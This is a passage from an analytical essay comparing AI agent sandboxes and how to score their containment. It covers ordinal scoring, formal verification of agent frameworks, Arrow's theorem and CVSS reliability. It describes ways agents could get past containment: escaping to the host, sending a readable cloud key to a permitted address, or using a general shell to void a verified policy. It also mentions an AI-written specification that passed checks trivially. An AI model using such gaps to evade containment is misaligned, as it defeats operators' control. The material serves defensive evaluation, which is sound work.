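| Engine version | Unchanged for 471 days | Unchanged for 399 days if self-hosted | Current | Current | Current |
| Public fuzzing of the engine | Test code exists but nobody runs it continuously | None | None | Continuous | Two narrow tests |

Two of these rows count the host's attack surface, but they rank the products very differently. On the light workload, which repeats a trivial command 100 times, arrakis sends the fewest kinds of system call to the host of the five products, yet it has the most risky kernel features within reach. Of the ten possible pairs of products, the two counts agree on the order of three and disagree on six. The remaining pair, microsandbox and Daytona, ties on the feature count. If the two counts were unrelated, we would expect about as many agreements as disagreements.

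The counts conflict partly because they measure different things. The system-call count measures the calls the isolation engine makes to the host during ordinary work. In a microVM, the guest's own kernel handles most of the agent's calls before they reach the host. The feature count measures how many features code inside the sandbox can reach. In a microVM, those features may belong to the guest's kernel, where a flaw would give an attacker control of the virtual machine but not yet the host.

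Neither count measures how many flaws the reachable code contains. In *A Formal Model for A System's Attack Surface*, Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing (2007) defined the attack surface as the methods, channels and data items through which an attacker can send data into a system or get data out. They proved that for the same attacker, a larger surface allows more potential attacks. But they define the surface relative to a particular environment, and stress that a large surface does not imply many vulnerabilities. The filter on Firecracker, the engine inside E2B, allows only 55 kinds of system call to the host, the shortest list that Andronchik and Lokhmakov could read, yet both of Firecracker's published vulnerabilities could let an attacker cross the boundary. Both flaws were in Firecracker's own code, and filtering system calls does not remove such flaws.

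A plain count, such as the count of 14 kernel features, also treats every item as equally dangerous. Manadhata and colleagues recall that an earlier comparison of Linux versions identified 14 classes of attack but relied on counting because there was no basis for weighting them.

Small choices of method can change the results too. In arrakis, 32 of the engine's 33 threads run with a system call filter, but the main thread does not. A tester who checked only the main thread would have recorded that the engine had no filter.

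Across the whole table, dominance ranks only one of the ten pairs, placing gVisor above Daytona because it is at least as good in every row. In every other pair, each environment is better than the other in at least one row. For example, E2B beats Daytona on exposure and leaks, but E2B's self-hosted version was missing a fix for a serious vulnerability that had been available for at least 44 days, while Daytona's default installation had all the recent fixes.

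### Why the study gives no overall ranking

Andronchik and Lokhmakov forbid combining the axes into a composite score, because operators care about them to different degrees and weaknesses on different axes need different remedies. They answer four separate questions instead.

| | Resists escape? | Hides the host? | Accepts extra hardening? | Receives fixes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis | With caveats | With caveats | Yes | No |
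| E2B, self-hosted | With caveats | Yes | Yes | No |
| microsandbox | With caveats | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| gVisor | Yes | With caveats | With caveats | Yes |
| Daytona | No | No | No | Yes |

With these coarser grades, dominance ranks five of the ten pairs, and microsandbox dominates three of the other four products. But the extra rankings appear only because the coarser grades discard information. The two researchers warn against reading microsandbox's row as "best overall". Its engine, libkrun, has no published vulnerabilities, but it has no public fuzzing either, and they found no academic study of it. They think that libkrun probably has no published vulnerabilities because nobody has looked for them, and they leave it out of the vulnerability ranking.

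Their rule that unmeasured does not mean safe matters when a comparison has missing measurements. A missing measurement could have any value, so the two environments can't be ranked on that axis yet. A dash in a fingerprint is different because it marks a known absence, and treating it as a 0 is reasonable.

The study's main finding is that engine classes separate cleanly on every architectural axis, while products within a class do not. The leak counts fit this well, with 0 or 1 for the microVMs, 2 for gVisor and 10 for the container. The feature count doesn't fit, since the container falls within the microVMs' range. A bigger problem is that the study includes only one user-space kernel and one container, so it can't separate the effect of a class from that of a product. Daytona's poor hardening result, for example, comes from how Daytona launches its containers, not from the underlying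 container engine, which accepts all seven measures.

### What defeats one environment but not the other

Scores and counts are both indirect. A more direct definition compares what would defeat each environment. Fix a threat model, and let D(A) be the set of all the attacks it allows that would defeat environment A. Then A is at least as strong as B if

D(A) ⊆ D(B),

meaning that everything that defeats A also defeats B. If something also defeats B but not A, then A is strictly stronger. This is the inclusion ordering. It needs no scores or weights, and hardly anyone would deny that A is stronger when the condition holds.

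The attacks that defeat one product rarely include all the attacks that defeat another if different teams built them. For example, a flaw in the host's kernel that any ordinary program can trigger might defeat nono, which relies on that kernel, but would not by itself let an agent out of E2B's virtual machine. An agent that reads a cloud key and sends it to a permitted address defeats E2B if the operator has put the key in its settings, whereas nono's proxy is meant to keep the key from the agent. Each set of attacks contains one that the other lacks, so the two environments can't be ranked this way.

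Even a microVM is not stronger than a container in the strict sense that every attack that defeats the microVM would also defeat the container. A bug in the program that runs the virtual machine can defeat the microVM, and a container doesn't include that program. People who call microVMs stronger usually mean that attacks of this kind are fewer or harder to find, which may well be true but is a claim about numbers and effort.

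Inclusion does hold when one design is a restricted version of the other. For example, two microVMs might be identical except that only one has an internet connection. An agent in the connected microVM can ignore the connection, so every attack that defeats the disconnected microVM also defeats the connected one. This argument fails if the restriction also adds a component. A new filter that parses the agent's traffic, for instance, might have bugs that open a route that did not exist before.

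### A limit proved for any behaviour

Nobody can list every attack on a real system, so the sets in the inclusion ordering are usually unknown. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, get round this for one part of an agent's environment by proving a limit that holds whatever the model does. They also apply inclusion to guarantees, by comparing the sets of situations that different guarantees cover:

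S(empirical) ⊆ S(distributional) ⊆ S(universal).

An empirical guarantee covers the cases that somebody tested, a distributional one covers inputs drawn from an assumed distribution, and a universal one covers every action the agent could express. The paper places ordinary sandboxing at the empirical level and its own method at the universal level. A universal guarantee fairly clearly implies a distributional one. It is less clear that a distributional guarantee implies an empirical one, because a tester may have tried an unusual input that the assumed distribution leaves out, and a low failure rate across a distribution does not guarantee success on any particular input.

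The proof concerns the agent framework, the ordinary software that receives the model's chosen action and carries it out. Moon and Varshney chose PocketFlow, a very small framework, with an interface that accepts four kinds of action. Their policy permits the agent to read files only inside its workspace, to call only tools on an approved list, and to take only a limited number of steps. The proof treats the model as a black box that may return any action of the permitted types at any time, so nothing depends on the model's training or intentions. In outline it goes like this:

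1. Write a simplified model of the framework, together with the policy, and prove that no sequence of actions can make the simplified model break the policy.
2. Show that the real framework and the simplified model start in matching states.
3. Show that for every step the framework can take, the simplified model can take a matching step, in response to the same action, that ends in a matching state.
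4. Show that whenever the simplified step obeys the policy, the matching real step does too.

By induction, every run of the framework has a matching run of the simplified model. The model's run obeys the policy throughout, so the framework's run does too. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, verified each part in seconds.

This is a much stronger result than a record of failed attacks, but it depends on what Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, the assumption that everything the agent can do to the outside world passes through the verified interface. That is plausible for an assistant that can only look up orders and draft replies, but much harder to satisfy for a coding agent. If one of the approved tools is a general command line, the proof shows only that the agent used an approved tool, and the agent can still do whatever the command line allows. Moon and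 Varshney acknowledge that a generic shell "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive". The method is therefore least useful for agents that run arbitrary code, and most of the sandboxes in the taxonomy exist because people want agents to do that.

The theorem also doesn't cover bugs in the Python runtime, the operating system or the hardware, so an operator still needs a sandbox underneath. A correct proof can also establish nothing useful. A language model wrote the formal specifications, and in one configuration it left a field blank because the template didn't suit the program. The rule about that field then held trivially, and all three of the researchers' quality checks passed.

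So a verified framework and a microVM can't be ranked against each other. The framework can refuse a forbidden tool call that the microVM would allow, and the microVM can contain a runtime bug that the proof ignores. The method can, however, rank two policies on the same framework. If policy B permits everything that policy A permits, and both proofs succeed, then A is at least as strict as B for every possible agent, as long as the assumption holds.

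### When a complete ranking exists

An operator who has one fixed threat model and a measure that suits it can rank every environment, provided the ranking is stated together with that threat model. Suppose an agent handles no secrets and the operator worries only about its code getting onto the host. On the taxonomy's scores for compute isolation, E2B ranks first with 4, nono and Claude Code tie on 3, and Leash is last with 2. If the operator instead worries only that the agent will see a cloud key, the relevant scores are those for credentials, where nono ranks first with 3 and E2B ties for last with Claude Code and Leash on 1.

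Configurations can be ranked when they are nested, meaning that each one only removes something from the one before. Numbering them 0, 1, 2, 3 then records a real order. This is often possible when an operator tightens one product step by step, but almost never when someone is choosing between vendors.

The familiar ranking of containers, user-space kernels and microVMs is neither nested nor tied to a precise measure, but there is a good argument for it. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted 11 published vulnerabilities in the isolation engines over two years, and about 3,500 in the Linux kernel. Many of those kernel flaws will be unreachable from inside a container, but any that an ordinary program can trigger threatens the host directly. In a microVM, an attacker who exploits the same flaw in the guest's kernel still needs a way past the virtual machine. AISI follows similar reasoning when it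 provides full virtual machines for its high-risk tests.

The engine class is therefore a sensible first guess when escape to the host is the main concern and little else is known about the products. Evidence about a particular product should readily override it. The taxonomy gives gVisor a 3 for compute isolation and microVMs a 4, but in the comparison of five products, only gVisor received an unqualified yes for resisting escape. Arrakis, a microVM, was running an engine more than fifteen months old that lacked fixes for two serious vulnerabilities, so its engine class would be a poor reason to choose it over gVisor.

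## Can the scores of separate layers be combined?

Neither E2B nor nono dominates the other, because each scores higher on some layers. Adding up the scores would rank them. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* gives no totals for its 26 fingerprints of seven scores each, but readers comparing that many scores may want to calculate their own. If each dash counts as 0, nono ranks higher, with 18 to E2B's 16.

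The rubric's top level is labeled 4, but any number above 3 would keep the levels in the same order. If the label were 5, E2B's total would rise to 19 because it has three scores at that level, while nono's would stay at 18 because it has none.

| | Total with levels 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Total with levels 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| nono | 18 | 18 |
| E2B | 16 | 19 |
| Claude Code | 14 | 14 |
| Leash | 11 | 11 |

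Changing the labels changes which product wins, even though the products are the same. Averages have the same problem, since each is the total divided by seven. In measurement theory, "nono has the higher total" is not a meaningful statement about ordinal scores. It could become meaningful if there were a reason to prefer one set of labels.

### What would fix the labels?

The comparison depends on the sizes of only three steps. Let b be the step from level 1 to level 2, c the step from 2 to 3, and d the step from 3 to 4. The step from 0 to 1 cancels, because each product scores above 0 on exactly six layers. E2B's total minus nono's is then

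3d − 2b − 3c.

If every step is worth 1, this is 3 − 5, so nono leads by 2. If b and c are each worth 1 but d is worth more than 1⅔, E2B leads.

As with the two operators' averages, the steps don't all have to be equal. If going from kernel to structural enforcement adds no more than going from software to kernel enforcement, nono's total is higher whatever the exact labels. But people who trust hardware boundaries would expect it to add more, and the rubric contains no evidence either way.

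That evidence would have to connect the levels to a quantity with its own units, such as how often environments at each level fail under a stated threat model, or how long skilled testers need to defeat them. It would also have to cover each layer separately, since a step up on the network layer may strengthen containment more than a step up on the files layer. *Step 6* (2019), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), which trains people to build composite indicators, sets a similar condition. It states that meaningful averages require interval-level variables and a "good enough" pattern of correlation among them.

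Weighting the layers doesn't remove the problem. Suppose an operator worries mostly about secrets and counts the credential score twice. nono then leads 21 to 17, but if we relabel the top level from 4 to 6, E2B leads 23 to 21. E2B scores 4 on compute isolation, resource limits and the filesystem, while nono has no 4s, so a high enough label for the top level will put E2B ahead under any weights that count at least one of those three layers.

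The weights in a sum also set an exchange rate between layers. If credentials have twice the weight of another layer, a gain of one step on credentials cancels a loss of two steps on the other. An operator who thinks credentials are "twice as important" probably doesn't have that rate in mind, and can't really set one while the sizes of the steps are unknown.

Better measurement would make more rules available. Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, give the result for ratio scales. If each of n layers had its own ratio scale, and the combined score had one too, the continuous rules that make sense would be products of powers:

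F(x₁, …, xₙ) = a · x₁^c₁ · … · xₙ^cₙ, with a > 0.

A weighted geometric mean has this form. Changing the unit on one layer multiplies every environment's result by the same factor, so the ranking does not change. Someone must still choose the exponents, but that choice would at least have a definite meaning.

### Rules that need only an order

For ordinal scores, Marichal and Mesiar call a rule comparison meaningful if relabelling all the inputs in the same order-preserving way never changes which of two results is higher. If the rule must also be continuous, treat all layers alike, and return 3 when every layer scores 3, only the order statistics qualify. An order statistic is the score at a fixed position after sorting from lowest to highest, such as the minimum, the second lowest, the median of an odd number of scores, or the maximum. These rules work because they always return one of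 the original scores. A result between 2 and 3 would depend on the distance between them, which ordinal scores don't specify.

| | Minimum | Second lowest | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nono | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| E2B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Code | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Leash | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The median ranks nono first, the maximum ranks E2B first, and the minimum gives every product the same score. Relabelling the scores changes none of these results, so we can't use that property to choose between the rules. The maximum is a poor summary of containment because a product with one excellent layer can score highly even if it lacks the other six. The minimum makes sense if one weak layer is enough to defeat the environment, but according to the taxonomy's announcement, no single product covers all seven layers, so every product would score 0.

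Leaving dashes out of the calculation would make this worse. Claude Code's minimum would rise to 1, while Leash's would stay at 0 because it has an explicit 0 for resource limits, even though neither product limits resources. A maker could then raise a product's minimum by declaring its weakest layer out of scope.

A rule doesn't have to treat all layers alike. According to *Aggregation functions for decision making* (2009), the non-decreasing rules that are meaningful when inputs and result share one ordinal scale are exactly the lattice polynomials, which are built from minimums and maximums alone. This abstract-sounding family is rather useful for containment, because its members can follow the routes that an attack might take. To steal a key over the network, an agent has to see the key and also send it out, so one good obstacle on that route may be enough. To take over the host, it has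 to get through the compute isolation. An operator worried about both could use

min(compute isolation, max(credentials, network)),

which scores each route by its best obstacle and the environment by its weaker route. nono and Claude Code get 3, and E2B and Leash get 2.

The project's manual, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, combines layers differently. It counts data theft as "addressed" only if the filesystem, network and credential scores are all at least 2, so the lowest of the three determines the result. Of the four products, only nono passes, as the others score 1 for credentials. But the manual's checklist also recommends disabling the network where possible, on the grounds that this eliminates data theft "in one step". A sandbox with no network device and freely readable keys would therefore count as only partly protected against data theft under the scoring rule, but fully protected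 under the checklist.

Whether to take the maximum or the minimum score depends on which routes out of the sandbox exist. According to the manual, an agent could write a key into code it generates, and that code might then leave the sandbox with the finished work. The maximum is too generous if that can happen, and the minimum is too strict if nothing ever leaves.

### Does a 3 mean the same on every layer?

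Every rule so far compares scores from different layers. The minimum of a file score and a network score is informative only if a 3 on one is as strong as a 3 on the other. The rubric's shared level names give some support to this, since a 3 is supposed to mean "kernel-enforced" everywhere. But the manual gives the same 3 to quite different things:

| Layer | Something that earns a 3 | What it leaves open |
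|---|---|---|
| Filesystem | The kernel blocks a list of sensitive paths | Most other files stay accessible |
| Network | A kernel filter checks addresses, ports and protocols | The agent can send any content to a permitted address |
| Action governance | The agent can only declare what it wants done | Whatever the declarations allow |
| Audit | Full telemetry, or a log that reveals tampering | The action itself, which a log does not stop |

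The kernel enforces the limits on both files and the network, and the agent can't opt out. The agent can't read a blocked file, but it may still send data the operator wanted to protect to a permitted address. For audit, a score of 3 mostly reflects how complete or trustworthy the record is. The level names plausibly rank the mechanisms within a layer, but equal scores in different layers don't necessarily mean equal protection.

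If the levels aren't comparable across layers, we can relabel each layer separately, so the minimum score no longer gives a consistent ranking. For the filesystem and network, E2B scores 4 and 2, while nono scores 3 and 3, so nono has the higher minimum, 3 to 2. If we double only the network labels, E2B scores 4 and 4, while nono scores 3 and 6, so E2B has the higher minimum, 4 to 3.

Marichal and Mesiar explain that when each layer's scores have their own independent ordinal scale, with no fixed endpoints, every comparison meaningful rule either gives all environments the same result or depends on a single layer. An operator could rank environments by compute isolation or by credentials, but no comparison meaningful rule can use both.

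There is a small exception if the bottom level means the same thing for every layer, which is plausible for "no enforcement". A rule could then put every environment with an uncovered layer at the bottom and rank the rest by one chosen layer. This rule would not rank E2B and nono against each other, because each leaves a layer uncovered and both would be at the bottom.

The theorem also covers only rules that work on any ordinal scale, however many levels it has. A committee could instead take the taxonomy's five levels as defined and record its judgement of each combination in a table, for instance deciding that a microVM with an open network and readable keys is worse than a container with neither. Relabelling the levels wouldn't change this table, because it refers to them by their definitions. Marichal and Mesiar note how much freedom this brings. For two inputs on an open scale, only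 four rules keep the result on the same scale under every relabelling (either input, the minimum and the maximum). For two inputs with five levels, there are 5²⁵ possible tables, or about 3 × 10¹⁷. However, with seven layers of five levels each, the committee would have to judge 78,125 combinations.

### Layers as voters

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a similar impossibility in 1950, starting from the question of how a society can combine its members' preferences. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* explains, the proof doesn't care whether the rankings come from people or from criteria. Applied to containment, each layer is a voter that ranks the environments. With at least three environments and two layers, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

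- It accepts every possible combination of rankings by the layers.
- It always produces a complete ranking without cycles.
- If every layer ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how the layers rank those two, whatever other environments are in the comparison.
- No single layer always gets its way.

The result of a majority vote among layers depends on how many layers the taxonomy counts, which is a design decision (the UK AI Security Institute uses three axes). On the four fingerprints, the vote produces a reasonable-looking ranking, with nono first, E2B and Claude Code tied, and Leash last. But nono beats E2B by only four layers to three. If the taxonomy scored reading files and writing files as two layers, and E2B led on both, the vote would be tied at four each. Totals are just as sensitive to the number of layers.

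Majority comparisons can also form cycles. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found real cases in a benchmark that scores 23 language models on 57 exam subjects. On formal logic, they compared models by accuracy, speed and brevity. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. They then searched through sets of three accuracy and efficiency measures and found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. Because they were looking for cycles, this doesn't show that cycles are the normal case, but they are clearly not just a theoretical possibility.

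Averaging each model's rank across the measures avoids cycles but breaks the condition that the order of two alternatives shouldn't depend on the others. When Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models this way in one subject, Claude-3-Opus ranked above GPT-3.5. Adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all of them, put GPT-3.5 above Claude-3-Opus, although neither model's results had changed. They found such reversals in 44 subjects. An operator who ranked sandboxes by average rank could see two products swap places because a third came onto the market.

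The impossibility disappears if the rankings have enough structure, for example if they are single-peaked. This means that the alternatives can be arranged in a line so that, for every criterion, one alternative ranks highest and those on each side of it rank lower the further away they are. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures, and in 1,426 of them the rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects. Apart from ties, the four fingerprints also have this structure. When the products are ordered E2B, nono, Claude Code, Leash, the scores on each layer never rise again after falling. Adding any of the other 22 products could break the pattern.

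The philosopher Susan Hurley objected to applying the theorem to criteria at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued partly that a criterion, unlike a person, can rank a given set of alternatives in only one way, so there is no point in demanding a rule that works for every possible ranking. This objection is good when an operator is choosing among four fixed products, but weaker when a public scheme has to score products nobody has built yet.

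Grades can also avoid Arrow's impossibility result, because "good" and "terrible" carry more information than "first" and "second". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that ranking alternatives by their median grade, with an odd number of graders, meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, who developed this approach, insist that graders must share a "common language". If graders may have very different thresholds for each grade, the grades carry no more information than rankings, and a closely related impossibility result applies. Putting each layer on its own interval scale wouldn't be enough either, because Amartya Sen showed that knowing the strength of each person's preferences doesn't avoid the impossibility unless those strengths can be compared between people. So the median is a valid score for an environment only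 to the extent that a 3 means the same on every layer.

### The weakest link in a claim

In *AI Sandboxes*, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) propose a rule that handles some of these difficulties well. They use "sandbox" broadly, for any bounded test environment, including driving simulators and industrial test rigs. They grade the evidence that a test provides on fifteen dimensions, such as containment, reproducibility and realistic timing. The four ordered grades are absent, weak, moderate and strong. They avoid numbers because a numerical score "would imply precision the evidence rarely supports".

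The rule begins with a claim D that someone wants to make about a deployment. Let Rel(D) be the dimensions whose failure would each be enough to invalidate the argument for D, and let e(d) be the grade on dimension d. The strongest grade that the claim can have is

L(D) = min e(d), taken over all d in Rel(D).

In one example, Singh and colleagues describe an agent that does well on tasks in WebArena and ToolSandbox, two test environments with simulated websites and tools. The tests can supply strong evidence on observability and reproducibility. But in this example there is no evidence that permission checks would contain the agent's power over real accounts, so the claim that it can safely use them is graded "absent", however many tasks it completes. The narrower claim that the agent completes tasks with the simulated tools doesn't need that evidence and can still stand.

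Tying the minimum to a claim avoids the four-way tie at 0, because only the dimensions that the claim needs count. Each of those dimensions is necessary, so the minimum is almost by definition the right rule. The grades are also more plausibly comparable across dimensions than the taxonomy's levels are, because "strong" always requires documented measurements and records that others can review. Assigning grades and choosing dimensions still involve judgement. Singh and colleagues require a reason for each choice and rule out dropping a dimension because its grade is inconvenient.

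Inflated grades do less damage to a minimum than to a sum, which rises when any score does. To raise a minimum, someone has to inflate the score of every dimension tied for lowest. Honest improvements can also fail to show, because better evidence on any other dimension doesn't change the minimum.

Singh and colleagues state that the rule provides neither "a probability of safety nor a lower bound on actual reliability". Even strong grades on every necessary dimension do not prove that those dimensions are jointly sufficient, because controls can interact. The rule usefully limits what a reader may conclude from the evidence, but it doesn't estimate how often the environment would fail.

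### Stacking two products

*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* scores stacked products by taking the higher score on each layer. Its example adds Warden, a policy tool from Stakpak, to E2B.

| Layer | E2B | Warden | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute isolation | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2. Resource limits | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 3. Filesystem boundary | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 4. Network boundary | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5. Credential management | 1 | 2 | 2 |
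| 6. Action governance | – | 2 | 2 |
| 7. Observability and audit | 1 | 2 | 2 |

This rule has a stronger claim to being meaningful than any of the single-number rules. It compares scores only within a layer, so it still holds if someone relabels each layer's scores differently. Marichal and Mesiar's theorem doesn't rule it out, because the rule produces seven scores rather than one. But a meaningful rule can still be false, and whether a stack is as strong on each layer as its better part depends on how the products work together.

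The stack is sometimes stronger than the rule predicts. If both products filter the network using their own lists of permitted addresses, and all traffic passes through both filters, the agent can reach only the addresses on both lists. These may be far fewer than either filter allows alone, but the rule doesn't account for the reduction. In the rule's other worked example, which combines Claude Code with nono, the resulting fingerprint is identical to nono's, so under the rule Claude Code's sandbox adds nothing to nono's.

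That might be nearly true, because both rely on the host's kernel for compute isolation, and a serious flaw in it could defeat both. Singh and colleagues warn more generally that controls sharing a compromised component still have a common point of failure. A third score of 3 might add very little if it depends on the same kernel, but a lot if it comes from an unrelated mechanism, and the fingerprint doesn't distinguish these cases.

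The stack can also be weaker than the rule predicts. Under the rule, Warden raises the credential score from 1 to 2, but the true score stays at 1 if the operator leaves the keys in E2B's settings, where the agent can still read them. Taking the maximum is right when the agent has to get past both products, but if it can choose which one to get past, the combined score should be the lower of the two.

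A limit may depend on the layer below it as well. According to the manual, no layer that relies on the compute boundary can be stronger than that boundary, because code that escapes the sandbox also escapes every limit enforced inside it. Suppose one product provides an ordinary container, scored 2, and another adds a network filter inside it, scored 3. The stacking rule gives the network a 3, but the manual's principle caps it at 2. A better formula for such a layer would be

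min(compute isolation of the stack, higher of the two layer scores).

This also holds when the levels are relabelled, provided that they are comparable between the two layers. The cap doesn't apply to limits enforced from outside, such as a credential proxy or a log on another machine, so the operator has to know where each product runs as well as its score.

The manual recommends checking a stack by running the project's testing program inside it and comparing the result with the predicted fingerprint. This could reveal exposed keys or a filter that traffic bypasses. It couldn't show whether two kernel-enforced limits are harder to defeat than one, because the program would report a 3 either way.

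## How well has CVSS, the main security score, held up?

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) converts ratings in ordered categories into a severity score from 0 to 10 for each vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone break a system's security rules. A US advisory council presented the first version in 2004, and the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) now owns and manages it. Because so many people have used CVSS for so long, researchers have been able to test how consistently raters apply it and whether attackers exploit the vulnerabilities that score highly.

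### From categories to a score

CVSS version 3.1, from 2019, has three groups of questions. The base questions cover the vulnerability itself, wherever it occurs. The other two groups are optional. Temporal questions cover things that change over time, such as whether a fix is available, and environmental questions cover the organisation that runs the software. Software makers and public databases usually publish base scores.

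To produce a base score, a rater picks one category for each of eight metrics. A fixed table then converts the categories to numbers.

| Metric | What the rater decides | Categories and their numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker must be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity | Whether the attack needs special preparation | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
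| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction | Whether someone else must do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability (three metrics) | How much of each is lost | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Scope | Whether the attack crosses a security boundary | Unchanged or changed, which selects the formula |

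Heartbleed, a famous bug from 2014, let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, which might contain passwords or keys. Manion (2017), in *Desperately Seeking Severity*, gives its categories. The attack works over the network, with low complexity, no privileges and no user interaction. It has unchanged scope and a high impact on confidentiality, but none on integrity or availability. The calculation goes like this:

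- Combined loss: 1 − (1 − 0.56)(1 − 0)(1 − 0) = 0.56
- Impact: 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595
- Exploitability: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887
- Base score: 3.595 + 3.887 = 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5

Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or more Critical, so Heartbleed is High. The same bug scored 5.0 under version 2.

If the scope is changed, impact has a stranger formula, 7.52(L − 0.029) − 3.25(L − 0.02)¹⁵, where L is the combined loss. The numbers for low and high privileges rise to 0.68 and 0.5, and the sum of impact and exploitability is multiplied by 1.08 and capped at 10.

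### What the critics object to

The best-known critique comes from Jonathan Spring and four colleagues at CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to vulnerabilities. They set it out in *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018) and *Time to Change the CVSS?* (2021). One objection is that the categories are ordinal, but the formula treats their numbers as if the distances and ratios between them were meaningful. The specification gives no reason for assigning a local attack 0.55, or for multiplying that by a number for privileges.

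These choices can change which vulnerability ranks higher. A common kind of flaw that lets someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it scores 7.8, slightly above Heartbleed. If "local" were worth 0.45 instead of 0.55, the four attack vectors would stay in the same order, but this flaw would score 7.4, slightly below Heartbleed.

The critics also object to how the formula was developed. According to *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022), members of the FIRST group that maintains CVSS assigned severity levels to a set of real vulnerabilities. FIRST then hired mathematicians to find an equation whose scores would fall in the right bands. They couldn't find one that fitted perfectly, so the specification allows a score to miss its band by up to 0.5 points. FIRST has not published the data needed to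 repeat the exercise. Art Manion, a co-author of the critique who also belonged to the maintaining group, told an interviewer, "We didn't even write it down that well internally" (TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*).

In the same interview, Manion said the biggest problem may be how people use the scores. Many organisations treat the base score as a measure of risk, although it doesn't account for attackers' interest in the flaw or what the affected machine does. FIRST's *User Guide* warns against assessing risk with CVSS alone, but it also describes a payment-card rule that a merchant's systems must not have any detected vulnerability with a score of 4.0 or higher.

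Context changes CVSS scores a lot. Manion's slides show that 47% of the vulnerabilities CERT/CC scored under version 2 were High on the base metrics. After its analysts added the temporal and environmental metrics, only 8% were High and 62% were Low.

In the mailing-list thread *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever* (2019), one participant defended CVSS, arguing that using the score on its own is a failure of basic vulnerability management because severity is only one part of an organisation's risk. That is a fair defence of the specification. But if a scheme publishes one convenient number and leaves the context optional, many people will predictably use only the number.

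### Do raters agree?

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who used CVSS at work and had, on average, more than six years' experience with it. The researchers wrote up two sets of four security problems and randomly assigned each participant one set to score. The researchers looked mainly at attack vector, user interaction and scope, because experienced raters had told them that people often argue about these metrics.

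Raters agreed least about scope, the metric closest to containment, which FIRST added in version 3 partly to capture cases such as an escape from a virtual machine. For each of the five vulnerabilities where the researchers studied scope, about 60% of participants chose "unchanged" and 40% chose "changed". One participant's summary was "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." A standard coefficient of agreement, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when their answers look random, was at most 0.08.

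A few such choices can change a score substantially. One test case was an Adobe Acrobat flaw that an attacker triggers through a malicious document. FIRST's documentation classifies this as a local attack with unchanged scope, which gives 7.8. A rater who sees the document as arriving over the network and the scope as changed gets 9.6, which is Critical. About 40% of the participants picked "network", and about 40% picked "changed".

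Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same problems again, and 68% of them put at least one in a different severity band than before. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed band.

These figures may overstate the problem. Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose difficult metrics, and the follow-up favoured vulnerabilities that had caused more disagreement the first time. Two of the four repeated cases were also missing precautions that some participants didn't regard as vulnerabilities. But excluding those two makes little difference, since 25 of the remaining 59 ratings still changed band. Wunder and colleagues also cite a 2015 study of CVSS version 2, which selected most of its vulnerabilities at random and found that 38% of ratings differed in severity from those in the US National Vulnerability Database.

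Years of working with CVSS had no detectable effect on how often participants chose the documented answer, but participants who consulted the documentation while scoring did better. About 30% of participants had never read it.

Official scorers can disagree far more widely. According to *CVSS is dead to us* (2025), the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rated one of its flaws Low because it required unusual circumstances, but the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave the same flaw 9.1 out of 10. Agreement between scorers may matter more from now on. The security company UpGuard reports that the national database stopped scoring most non-critical vulnerabilities in April 2026, so users have to rely on scores from many other organisations.

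Most participants in the study by Wunder and colleagues knew that scores differ between raters, and most still found CVSS useful. One wrote, "While I like CVSS for the questions it asks, I dislike the scoring." The categories give people who disagree something specific to discuss, such as whether an attacker needs an account, and the final number doesn't show that detail.

### Does the formula match expert opinion?

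Mell and colleagues offer the best defence of the formula in a report for NIST, the US standards agency. The report's second author, Jonathan Spring, was the lead author of the critique. They concede that arithmetic on ordered categories is usually invalid and that nobody has justified the equation's form. They ask whether the equation still ranks vulnerabilities as experts would.

Twelve experts from the group that maintains CVSS, including Spring, compared 66 combinations of categories in pairs. These combinations accounted for 90% of the vulnerabilities with version 3.1 scores in the national database. For each pair, an expert said whether the two were equally severe or one was more severe or much more severe. The experts had instructions to rely on personal judgement and not on existing CVSS scores. The comparisons took each expert three and a half hours on average.

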